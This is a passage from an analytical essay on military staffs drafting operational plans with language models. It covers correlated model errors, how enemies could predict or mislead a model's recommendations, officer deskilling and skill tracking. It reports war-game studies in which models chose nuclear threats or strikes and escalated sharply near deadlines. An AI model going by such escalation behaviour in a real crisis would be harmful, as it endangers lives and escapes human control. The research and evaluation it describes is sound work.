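Here x is the share of people using the AI, H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, A is the difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and B is the difference between one of each. If H is 0.5, A is 0.4 and B is 0.6, variety is 0.5 when nobody uses the AI and 0.4 when everyone does. When half the people use it, variety rises to 0.525, because AI-assisted pieces differ more from unaided pieces than unaided pieces differ from each other. The researchers saw variety peak at partial use like this when the AI drew on five models and a range of personas. A force might similarly get more varied plans if only some of its staffs start from the model's draft.

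But their measure compares the content of texts and doesn't show whether two plans would fail for the same reason. One plan might use boats and the other a pontoon bridge, and the same flood could ruin both.

How similar different staffs' plans become depends largely on which part of the work they delegate to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to make predictions from the same data. It concludes that AI may standardise the details of people's code but not their strategies, unless they delegate the strategy too. Fort Polk's officers devised their own scheme and used AI to turn it into an order, so ten such staffs might produce similar-looking documents containing different plans. A model-first staff also delegates the first version of the scheme. In the contests, more uniform entries also lost more accuracy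 when the organisers scored them on hidden data, which suggests that the competitors may have shared a weakness that the visible data did not expose.

### What each remedy separates

A force can try to make its staffs' errors less alike in four main ways, which deal with different sources of error.

| Change | Errors it can separate | Errors that may remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Faults in one vendor's model or its updates | Gaps in common training data, false intelligence |
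| Other data | Missing, outdated or false reports | The model's habits |
| Other prompts | Bias from one template's wording or emphasis | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| A human draft | The model's habits and blind spots | Mistaken doctrine, problems that are hard for everyone |

**Another model** is easy to add once a department has bought several. But *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that models with different names often have similar designs, training text and tuning methods. Suppose five of the ten staffs use one model and five use another, and each model fails 3 per cent of the time. If the two models' failures are unrelated, all ten crossings fail only 0.09 per cent of the time, but at least five fail about 6 per cent of the time. The average number of failed crossings stays at 0.3, because total losses become rarer while partial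 losses become more frequent. If half of each model's failures are common to both, all ten crossings still fail about 1.5 per cent of the time.

The second model should also be about as good as the first. Chen found that votes among three models of unequal quality averaged 10 points below the best of the three on a hard set of questions. When the models were similar in quality, a vote among three different models scored about 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best one. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, employers as a group hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of five companies. They did less well with a more varied random selection of models, and worst when they all used the same one.

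A headquarters that has several models check a draft plan must also decide how many objections should stop it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses the votes of 28 models, shows that the best number depends on how often the models err together and which mistake is worse. If approving a bad river crossing is much worse than rejecting a good one, a single objection may be enough, though this rule still fails when every model overlooks flooding at the site.

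Different data can correct mistakes that changing the model would not. In the Colombian test, two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Giving the models those documents would have been more useful than adding a sixteenth model. For the crossings, the equivalent is a separate engineer's report from each riverbank. If all ten staffs rely on one central map, an outdated water level can spoil every plan, whichever model they use.

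Changing the prompt is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Nguyen and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so we can't tell from their results how much the personas helped. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the prompt did not eliminate one model's tendency to write similar code. A planner can get a different plan by forbidding the first site, but the model may make the same mistake about the bank at the next one.

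A human draft is the most burdensome remedy, but not every staff has to write one. Suppose three of the ten staffs write and follow their own plans, failing 10 per cent of the time, while the other seven follow the shared model. All ten crossings then fail together only 0.003 per cent of the time, but the expected number of failures rises from 0.3 to 0.51, and the seven staffs that share the model still fail together 3 per cent of the time. If the three staffs instead failed 52 per cent of the time, the expected number of failures would be 1.77 and all ten crossings would fail together about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the force would accept more failures for less protection against losing every crossing.

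Those three staffs should also avoid comparing plans too early. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity* (2026) cites research in which groups solved problems better when only some of their subgroups were in contact. If one confident planner circulates a sketch early, all three staffs may settle on the same plan.

Even staffs that never speak to each other are less independent than the ten-crossing table assumes, because their officers have studied the same doctrine and read the same intelligence. Suppose errors in the doctrine cause all ten staffs to fail together 2 per cent of the time, and independent failures bring each staff's total failure rate to 10 per cent. All ten crossings then fail about 2 per cent of the time, instead of once in ten billion. If the doctrine causes them all to fail 3 per cent of the time, they are no safer from losing all ten crossings than staffs that follow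 the shared model, and they still have more than three times as many failures on average.

The model may also repeat the doctrine's mistakes. COA-GPT's prompt includes doctrine, so an outdated rule about river crossings could spoil both its draft and the staff's. When several divisions pool their test results, they should count the problems on which every staff and every model failed, because a human draft would not have helped with those.

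## Opponents who predict or mislead the model

An enemy commander, unlike a flood, can choose where to put his guns based on the route he expects his opponents to take. If he knows that their staff's model tends to recommend routes over low ground, he can exploit this in two ways. He can predict the model's plan, perhaps by giving a similar problem to a similar model, and prepare for it. He can also use dummy vehicles or fake radio traffic to mislead the model into recommending the plan he wants.

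Staffs need different defences against an enemy who predicts the model's plan and one who misleads the model. Better intelligence about the river does little against an enemy who expects the sensible plan, and a surprising plan can still fail if it relies on false reports.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose the division can attack in the north or the south, and the enemy has enough reserves to defend only one of them. The division's chances of success are:

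| | Enemy defends the north | Enemy defends the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 40% | 80% |
| Attack south | 60% | 20% |

The division succeeds more often by the northern route than by the southern if neither is defended (80 per cent against 60) or if both are (40 against 20). But if the model always recommends the north and the enemy expects this, he defends the north and the division succeeds only 40 per cent of the time.

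The division can do better by tossing a coin. If it attacks north with probability p, its chance of success is

0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) if the enemy defends the north

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) if he defends the south

The two are equal, at 50 per cent, when p is one half. Even an enemy who knows the division's whole method can't push its chances below 50 per cent unless he knows how the coin landed. Game theorists call this the equilibrium mix.

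A little variety in the model's recommendations is not enough. If it recommends the north in 80 per cent of its drafts and the south in the rest, an enemy who always defends the north holds the division to 44 per cent.

Predictability also matters less than this example suggests if the enemy often guesses wrong. A division that always attacks north does better than the coin toss unless the enemy defends the north more than three quarters of the time. And if a northern attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time even against a prepared defence, the division should always attack there, since a southern attack succeeds at most 60 per cent of the time. A chief of staff therefore needs to ask whether the best plan would still be better than the alternative if the enemy had prepared only for the best plan.

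### Grading a plan against an unprepared enemy

A grader who tests each plan against an enemy who has not prepared for it would give the northern attack an 80 per cent chance of success and the coin toss 70 per cent. Against an enemy who knows the division's habits, the northern attack has a 40 per cent chance and the coin toss 50 per cent. The grader would therefore recommend the northern attack when the coin toss is the better policy against that enemy.

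COA-GPT's test had this weakness and, as far as the published accounts show, so did the DASH experiments. Two simulations from 2026 roughly indicate how much a better opponent matters. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-generated plans in 50 invented scenarios. The plans won 92 per cent of the simulated battles against a single random enemy response, but 82 per cent when the enemy drew eight responses and used the best. No language model wrote these plans, and the battle model was very simple, so the ten-point drop is only an illustration.

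Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, used language models to write plans and tested seven of them in a simulated fight between air and ground forces. On average, the plans succeeded about 71 per cent of the time against an opponent who did not predict the planned movements, and about 60 per cent against one who predicted them well. The plan that did best against the first opponent succeeded 84 per cent of the time, but only 53 per cent against the second, tying for the lowest rate of the seven plans.

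An opponent with a poorer prediction program did hardly better than the one who made no predictions. Two of the plans succeeded much more often against the opponent with the poorer program, perhaps because decoys misled it. So an enemy who relies on a bad forecast of the division's plan may be worse off than one who only watches the river.

These opponents predicted where forces would move next, which is easier than predicting a plan before anyone moves. The attackers also had to follow their plan to the end, whereas a real division could change it. A headquarters can get a more relevant figure from its own tests. The officer who plays the enemy should fight against some of the plans without preparation, and against others after reading several of the model's drafts for similar problems. The difference between the plans' success rates in the two cases shows how much predictability weakens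 them.

### How predictable model plans are

Researchers began comparing models with military experts when the models were much weaker. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams, made up of 214 national-security experts, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a war-game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number of such actions was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. An enemy who knew how experts behave could have predicted these models' choices only roughly.

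The researchers also described some simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to the models' choices. A staff that asked one of those models to plan as a bolder commander would might well have got the model's usual plan.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models write their own advice on a version of the same crisis. They asked each model the same question many times and scored how much its answers differed, with zero meaning identical texts. They checked the score by making controlled changes to other texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. All five models' answers to the crisis varied more than rewording could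 explain, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

Even substantive differences between drafts may not matter to the enemy. Two drafts can differ on timings, supply and the order of march but place the river crossing at the same site, and the enemy needs to know only the site to decide where to put his guns.

The opposite mistake is to treat similar texts as similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models often give very similar answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same clustering among 23 models in 13 languages, while people's answers varied more. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 2025 paper's measure can mistake a shared format for a shared idea. Between 20 and 32 per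 cent of pairs that expressed different ideas passed the measure's threshold for similarity.

When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers by idea instead, one idea still dominated. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The answers also included 36 rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt made them more varied. The study didn't test battle plans, but it suggests how a model could be predictable by default and still produce alternatives when asked.

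More recent research on crises avoids the problem of wording by giving models fixed options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models escalation scenarios and had them choose among five responses, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. On average, the models gave the same answer all five times on 43 per cent of the prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

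These figures imply that an enemy who gave the same prompt to the same model once would get the staff's answer about two times in three. A real enemy would do worse if he lacked the staff's prompt and intelligence, though he could improve his guess by asking the model many times. The options tested were levels of force, and a model's choice of crossing site may be more or less consistent.

Variation between a model's runs would not be much use to a commander who wants to surprise the enemy, because unpredictability helps only if the commander would accept every plan the model might produce. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others.

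Opponents can also learn a model's habits by playing against it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including some games between copies of the same model. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually chose restraint. Its rivals came to expect this and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against them. With a deadline, it often escalated sharply near the end and won six of eight games. In two of those, Gemini's forecasts cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 struck.

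An enemy who studies a model in quiet exercises may therefore misjudge it in a crisis. But there were only 21 games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. *Age of LLM* (2026) also found that models had stable individual styles in a two-player strategy game with hidden information.

### Drawing lots between sound drafts

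If the enemy can consult a similar model but can't replicate the division's staff, the staff can make its plan harder to predict by writing it without the model. Alternatively, it can ask the model for a northern plan and a southern plan, check both, and toss a coin to choose between them. Checking a second plan takes time, but often less than writing one from scratch.

The quality of the staff's plans matters too. Suppose they are 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than the model's on either route, whatever the enemy does. Even with the best possible mix of north and south, the staff's plans succeed 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as the model's northern plan against an enemy who is waiting for it.

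More generally, a staff with worse plans has to be enough harder to predict to make up for them:

required difference in predictability = loss in plan quality ÷ loss when the enemy is prepared

If the staff's plans are 10 points worse than the model's, and enemy preparation makes either kind of plan 40 points worse, the staff's plans do as well overall only if the enemy foresees them at least 25 percentage points less often. A division can test whether this holds by giving an opposing team a commercial model, published doctrine and a map, then asking the team to guess the crossing site in both kinds of plan.

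A staff's own plans may also be predictable. The U.S. Army publishes much of its doctrine, so an enemy can read it. People are also bad at being unpredictable, as one of the experiments in Foster (2026), *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows. Six current models played a game in which two players each secretly choose one of two options. One player wins more when the choices match, and the other when they differ. The player who wants a match should choose each option half the time, even when one offers a much larger prize, because the opponent will avoid giving that prize away. When the prize was largest, the models chose the option offering it 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time, and people in an earlier laboratory experiment had chosen it 96 per cent of the time.

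The river crossing has the same trap. Suppose a new road raised an undefended northern attack's chance of success from 80 per cent to 100. Few people would guess that the division should then attack north less often, 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, because the enemy has more reason to defend the north. Foster notes that professional tennis players and footballers come closer to the right mix, but they face the same choice every week, and most planners don't get that practice with river crossings.

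The model shouldn't make the random choice either. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the correct mix and then settled on one option anyway. Even when he told the models which probabilities to use, they nearly always picked the more likely option, and showing them their earlier choices didn't help. When told to choose evenly, five of the six models switched options in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, so an enemy who had just faced a northern attack could expect a southern one next.

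A random-number tool largely solved the problem when Foster told the models what odds to use. When they had to choose their own odds, four of the six remained exploitable because they often ignored the tool or used it badly. An opponent who had studied their choices could earn roughly 4 to 14 per cent more than against a perfect player. The games were abstract, and Foster tested smaller models rather than the most capable ones. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that the training that makes models follow instructions and behave well also makes them less random, which may be one reason they are predictable.

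An officer should therefore set the odds for each plan, then choose among them with a die or a random-number program. The draw should include only plans that have passed the staff's checks. It should come as late as preparations allow, because the enemy can see signs of the chosen plan, such as a column of bridging trucks turning north. The commander must also be prepared to follow the result, because if he redraws whenever it is south, he will attack north every time.

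The staff can still improve on a coin toss if they know something the model doesn't. Suppose an officer who grew up near the river knows of a ford that is missing from the map and the model's data. If an attack across the ford succeeds 55 per cent of the time when it is undefended, and the enemy doesn't know the ford exists, attacking there beats the coin toss. But the officer can describe the ford in a few minutes, and the model can draft the crossing.

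### Decoys and false reports

Choosing at random only partly protects against deception. Suppose a division receives reports that the enemy is defending the north. If the reports are true, the division should attack south, where it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the vehicles in the north are dummies and the real reserve is in the south, a southern attack succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, while a northern attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

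The division should go south only if the reports are more than 75 per cent likely to be true. If they are 60 per cent likely to be true, attacking north succeeds 56 per cent of the time and attacking south succeeds 44 per cent of the time. Ignoring the reports and tossing a coin gives a 50 per cent chance of success whether or not they are true, so the enemy gains nothing by placing dummies. But the toss can't help if the deception spoils both plans, as it would if the enemy had hidden guns that could reach both sites.

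A model can go wrong by taking a report at face value. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios with missing or contradictory intelligence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with good information, 0.74 when 40 per cent of it was missing and 0.48 when 40 per cent was contradictory. Models tended to follow one line of reporting and ignore whatever conflicted with it. This is troubling because contradictions are a sign that some of the reporting is wrong. A careful enemy would try to keep his decoys and radio traffic consistent, which would leave fewer contradictions to notice.

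Those scores are for models alone, so they cannot show that officers would do better with the same reports. A staff that writes its plan first still reads the same intelligence summary, and dummy tanks can fool people too. A War on the Rocks article points out that the enemy can exploit officers' trust in the machine without touching its software. The article plausibly argues that experienced planners are needed to catch polished but flawed plans, but it does not test how often they catch deception.

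Officers may have knowledge that never reached the model, and they may doubt some of the information that did. An intelligence officer may remember that the enemy used dummy vehicles last month, or that the sensor reporting the northern armour failed yesterday. But the staff won't necessarily use such knowledge. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, workers got no overall benefit from combining their own knowledge with the AI's predictions.

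A little direct evidence supports expert judgment of plans. Huang and colleagues asked human experts and a language model to rank the seven plans, then compared the rankings with a simulation against the predicting opponent. The experts' only error was to swap the top two plans, while the language model made larger mistakes. But the comparison is hard to rely on, because the simulation ranked last a plan that the paper elsewhere lists as the most successful against the same opponent. The comparison also tested whether experts could see that a plan was exposed, not whether they could spot a false report.

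Suspicion can also cause mistakes. The officers at the Army's staff college who challenged a model's estimate of losses found that they had made the hidden assumption themselves. A staff that dismisses every report of a defended north will attack into that defence whenever the report is true, and will succeed 40 per cent of the time when it could have succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

Writing a full staff draft is a slow way to bring out what officers know and doubt. Before they open the model's draft, they could spend ten minutes listing facts missing from its files, reports they distrust and the reasons for each doubt. Someone can then rerun the model, leaving out one doubtful report at a time. If removing a report moves the planned crossing from south to north, the staff should look for confirmation from a source that the enemy would have had to deceive separately, such as a patrol on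 the bank.

The division can find out whether this works by adding false reports to its planted-fault test. One group of officers would make the list before reading the draft, a second would write a full plan first, and a third would start with the draft. The division would then count the false reports each group caught and the true ones it threw out.

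## Keeping officers able to plan and to check plans

Officers who can list the doubtful reports before they open the model's draft probably learned to by writing plans themselves. If the model writes almost every draft, they will get less of that practice, and their successors may never get much. Any resulting loss of skill (deskilling) might cause no trouble for years, as long as the model is available and its drafts are good.

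An officer needs three abilities and may lose one while keeping the others. Planning unaided means turning the orders, a map and the intelligence summary into a plan that the division can carry out. Checking means finding the faults in someone else's plan, such as a convoy that arrives after the attack it should supply. Taking over means carrying on without the model when it becomes unavailable halfway through an operation. An engineer may see at once that a bridge won't hold a tank but be unable to plan the artillery's part in a crossing. A good planner may take over badly if she doesn't know why the model put the reserve on the east bank.

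### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator does the rest, watches the machine, and takes over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. But because the machine has been doing the ordinary work that used to keep the operator in practice, a once experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one by the time an emergency comes.

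Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as to manual control. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing what happens. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, which later operators would not have done. Similarly, majors who learned to plan at the map may be able to fix a bad draft today, but captains who have only edited drafts may not be able to when they become majors.

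Her point about taking over also applies to military staffs. Manual operators sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has no such preparation and has to act on very little information. A staff that loses the model during a river crossing may have the timetable but not know which timings can slip.

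Checking is difficult for a different reason, which is that operators must judge the decisions of a machine that managers installed because it makes better decisions than they do. This difficulty only partly applies to planning staffs, since an officer can calculate a bridge's load without being able to write a better plan. It applies more to questions with no such calculation, such as when to release the reserve.

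Bainbridge drew on research about operators and pilots but did not measure what happens to planners. Her argument is a good reason to expect planners to lose skill, but we can't tell from it how fast this would happen or how much practice would prevent it.

### What happened to experienced doctors

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, using it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

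The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. Allowing for the margin of error, the rate fell by between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study was observational, and the two periods differed in more than the software. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and their caseload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what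 they find. With more patients to examine, the doctors may have spent less time looking.

Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. In trials, such software usually raises detection, by about 8 percentage points on average. So something besides lost skill, perhaps a change in the patients or the workload, may have lowered detection both with and without the software.

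A longer study points the other way. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years and compared 4,712 matched examinations, half with software and half without. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even without the software, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. This study wasn't randomised either, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, notes that the software's developers were on the research team.

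The doctors in both studies kept practising without the software. The Polish doctors still did almost half their examinations unaided after it arrived, and the other centre had installed it in only half its rooms. Neither study can therefore show what happens to experts who stop doing the task themselves, as a staff might if it always started from the model's draft. If the fall in the Polish study was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

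The kind of decline also matters, if the Polish study found one. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. A doctor who has stopped concentrating may recover quickly once he knows that he is the only one checking the screen, but one who has forgotten what to look for needs retraining.

### Learning with a machine's help

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, but mostly about people learning something new. Their results therefore apply more to officers who have yet to learn planning than to those who are already experienced.

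*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, when nobody had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutoring version with more structured support largely avoided the harm.

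A few minutes of AI help can make people worse at solving problems without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which was removed for the last three problems. In the larger of two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 77 per cent. (The first experiment found a gap of 17 points, but its rules for excluding people may have exaggerated it.) People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, against 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or explanations. They chose how to use it, so part of that difference may come from existing differences between the two groups.

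A few studies tested people after a delay or tested professionals. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 120-person trial in which those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another trial, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz and did not finish significantly faster. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites research that found no later loss, and warns that short trials cannot establish a lasting loss.

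The experiment closest to the chief of staff's choice tested essay writing. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of writing about a public policy. One group had to submit a position and a short outline before the AI panel opened, then record a disagreement with the AI and rewrite the text themselves. A second group was told to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay unaided.

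On that second essay, the people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower for reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than people who never had AI. Those who had outlined first did not score lower than the people without AI. They had also written better essays while the AI was available, and their whole procedure took only about a minute longer than adopting the AI's text.

This result gives some reason to think that a short sketch of the crossing site, the main effort and the reserve might keep officers in practice with far less work than a full plan. However, a staff that starts from the model's draft and checks it thoroughly does much more than the group that adopted the text. The outline group also had to disagree and rewrite, so the experiment can't show how much the outline itself contributed. A gap after twenty minutes also isn't evidence that people lose skill over years.

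There is less research on checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one study that repeatedly tested people on new items just after they had used AI, and their accuracy fell over several weeks. That is a reason for concern about officers who mostly review drafts, though checking claims is simpler than checking a plan.

No military evidence shows whether officers plan or check plans worse after months of working with a model. War on the Rocks warns that a staff may lose the habit of planning without machines, but it reports no measurement of such a loss. The accounts of the Air Force's experiments, the staff colleges' trials and the rotation at Fort Polk don't report one either. We therefore don't know whether model-first planning has already deskilled staffs.

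### When the model is unavailable

A division in the field can lose its model if the enemy jams or cuts the network, or if the headquarters has to stop transmitting to avoid being located. A copy of the model on a local server would survive a cut link, but not the loss of the server or its power. War on the Rocks also proposes smaller headquarters, which would be easier to disperse and hide, but concedes that a small staff may not have enough people to cope with a severed link or the loss of a section chief. A headquarters that cuts planners because the model does their work needs the remaining planners to be better at working without it.

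Whether it should keep them in practice by having them write live plans, meaning plans for real operations, depends on how often the model will be unavailable. Suppose that the model's plans succeed 90 per cent of the time, those of a practised staff 60 per cent and those of an unpractised staff 45 per cent. Suppose too that writing and carrying out one live plan in five without the model is enough to keep the staff practised. While the model works, the division's success rate is then

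0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent

which is 6 points lower than if it always used the model. When the model is unavailable, the practised staff succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 45, a gain of 15 points. If u is the share of plans that fall due while the model is unavailable, the practice pays only when

15u > 6(1 − u), or u > 6 ÷ 21, which is about 29 per cent

| Plans due without the model | No practice | One live plan in five | Exercises that keep the staff at 60% |
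|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 87% |
| 29% | 77% | 77% | 81.3% |
| 40% | 72% | 74.4% | 78% |

The last column assumes that exercises preserve the skill completely. If they do, exercises are better than practice on live plans at every level of availability, because no unit has to carry out a weaker plan so that its headquarters can practise.

The 29 per cent break-even depends heavily on how much practice a staff needs, which nobody has measured. If practising on one live plan in twenty were enough, it would lower the success rate by only 1.5 points while the model works, and the break-even would fall to 9 per cent. The calculation also gives every plan equal weight, although the enemy is most likely to attack the network when a battle matters most. If success without the model is worth three times as much as success with it, the break-even for practising on one plan in five falls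 to about 12 per cent.

Practice at writing plans may also make officers better at repairing the model's. Suppose practised officers repair half of its bad drafts and unpractised officers a fifth. The model's plans then succeed 95 per cent of the time when practised officers check them and 92 per cent when unpractised officers do. Having officers write one live plan in five now lowers the overall success rate by 4 percentage points instead of 6, and the break-even falls to 21 per cent. Better checking alone would rarely justify the practice. If the model were always available, practised officers would have to repair three quarters of the bad drafts for the practice to break even, even if unpractised officers repaired none.

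### What exercises can replace

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A planning exercise is the military version of a simulator. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends simulation-supported planning exercises with compulsory time for reflection, but bases this on judgment rather than test results.

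Language models could reduce the number of people needed to run such exercises. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the Army's staff college in which 61 students acted as a division staff planning a river crossing. One medical officer with little targeting experience played the corps headquarters above them, supported by a model. The model supplied daily reports on the enemy and neighbouring divisions. When the officer put one of those divisions twelve hours behind schedule, the model generated new questions for intelligence about the gap between the units.

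In this arrangement the model provides the problem and the officers do the planning, so a battalion could practice more without tying up a real headquarters. The article doesn't measure whether the students became better planners, and it warns that a model can invent plausible damage reports and produce long documents with little in them. The model's daily summaries averaged twenty pages, compared with three or fewer in earlier years, so the students may have spent some of their practice time reading.

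Supporters of live planning can reasonably reply that officers learn from what happens to their plans, and in an exercise an umpire decides what happens. An umpire who overlooks the mud on the approach road will teach the staff to overlook it too. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so simulators can teach general ways of solving problems but cannot rehearse every emergency. Exercises also seldom reproduce a commander who changes his mind at midnight or a neighbouring unit that doesn't answer the radio.

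If exercises keep the staff's success rate at only 50 per cent and live planning keeps it at 60, live planning adds 10 points when the model is unavailable. It still lowers success by 6 points the rest of the time, so it breaks even when the model is unavailable 37.5 per cent of the time. That is higher than the 29 per cent for a staff with no other practice, because exercises already preserve some of the staff's skill. Live planning would justify many weaker plans only if it taught a great deal that exercises don't. The staff can also write its own plan for a real operation and let the commander use the model's. This gives the officers real data and a real deadline, and takes hours away from checking instead of lowering success by 6 points, although they never find out whether their own plan would have worked.

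The other half of the reply is harder to answer because a staff may get worse at checking plans even as its results improve. Suppose that 10 per cent of the model's drafts are bad and the officers repair 60 per cent of those, so 4 per cent of the final plans fail. Two years later, only 5 per cent of the drafts are bad, but the officers repair just 30 per cent of them, so 3.5 per cent of the final plans fail. The commander sees fewer failures and has no reason to suspect that the officers now repair bad drafts half as often.

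### Records that would reveal decay

The headquarters therefore has to score its officers separately from the plans they produce with the model. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people worked on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could ask for AI help. Predictions based on the middle period overestimated how well those who had used the help would later do alone, and underestimated how well the others would do. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. After the unaided rounds, those who had used AI also rated their success higher than those who hadn't, although they had no reliable advantage, so officers' own confidence is a poor measure of their skill too.

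To track how well officers plan, the headquarters should have them write a few plans unaided each quarter, on new exercise problems, and record each plan's score and how long it took. The time matters because in Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who had had easy access to help were as accurate afterwards as people who had had none, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. A staff that slowed down in the same way might still write a sound plan but finish it after the crossing was due to start. Graders should score old and new plans mixed together, with the dates removed, and the problems should be equally hard from year to year. Otherwise a change in the problems could look like a change in the officers, as a change in patients may have done in Poland.

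To test how well officers check plans, the staff should record how many planted faults they find and how many sound items they wrongly reject. The faults should be planted in exercises, because officers who found deliberate errors in live drafts might stop trusting the model. Bainbridge saw this danger in making machines fail on purpose. To test how well officers take over from the model, someone should cut it off without warning partway through an exercise and time how long the staff needs to issue its next sound order. The staff should also write down what it had to look up, since that shows what it didn't know about its own plan.

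Staffs should report all these scores separately for officers who learned to plan before the models arrived and those who learned with them. A staff-wide average could stay steady for years while the older officers' higher scores offset the younger officers' lower ones.

A decline in officers' ability to check plans is easier to detect than a decline in their ability to make them. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a headquarters needs about 40 planted faults in each period to detect a drop from 60 to 30 per cent in the share its officers find. It needs about 170 unaided plans in each period to detect a drop from 60 to 45 per cent in their success rate, so several headquarters would have to pool their results.

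The division should also log every time it loses access to the model in exercises and operations, and how many plans fell due before access returned. This count is more useful than the hours of lost service, because a two-hour failure just before an attack may affect more plans than a quiet weekend without a network. The chief of staff needs the count to tell whether the division is near the 29 per cent at which practice on live plans becomes worthwhile.

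## Who answers for a plan the staff did not write

Suppose a division crosses a river using a language model's plan, the reserve arrives too late and forty soldiers die. An investigator asks who decided to hold the reserve so far back. The model wrote that part of the plan, the operations officer read it at three in the morning and saw nothing wrong with it, and the commander approved the whole plan at half past five.

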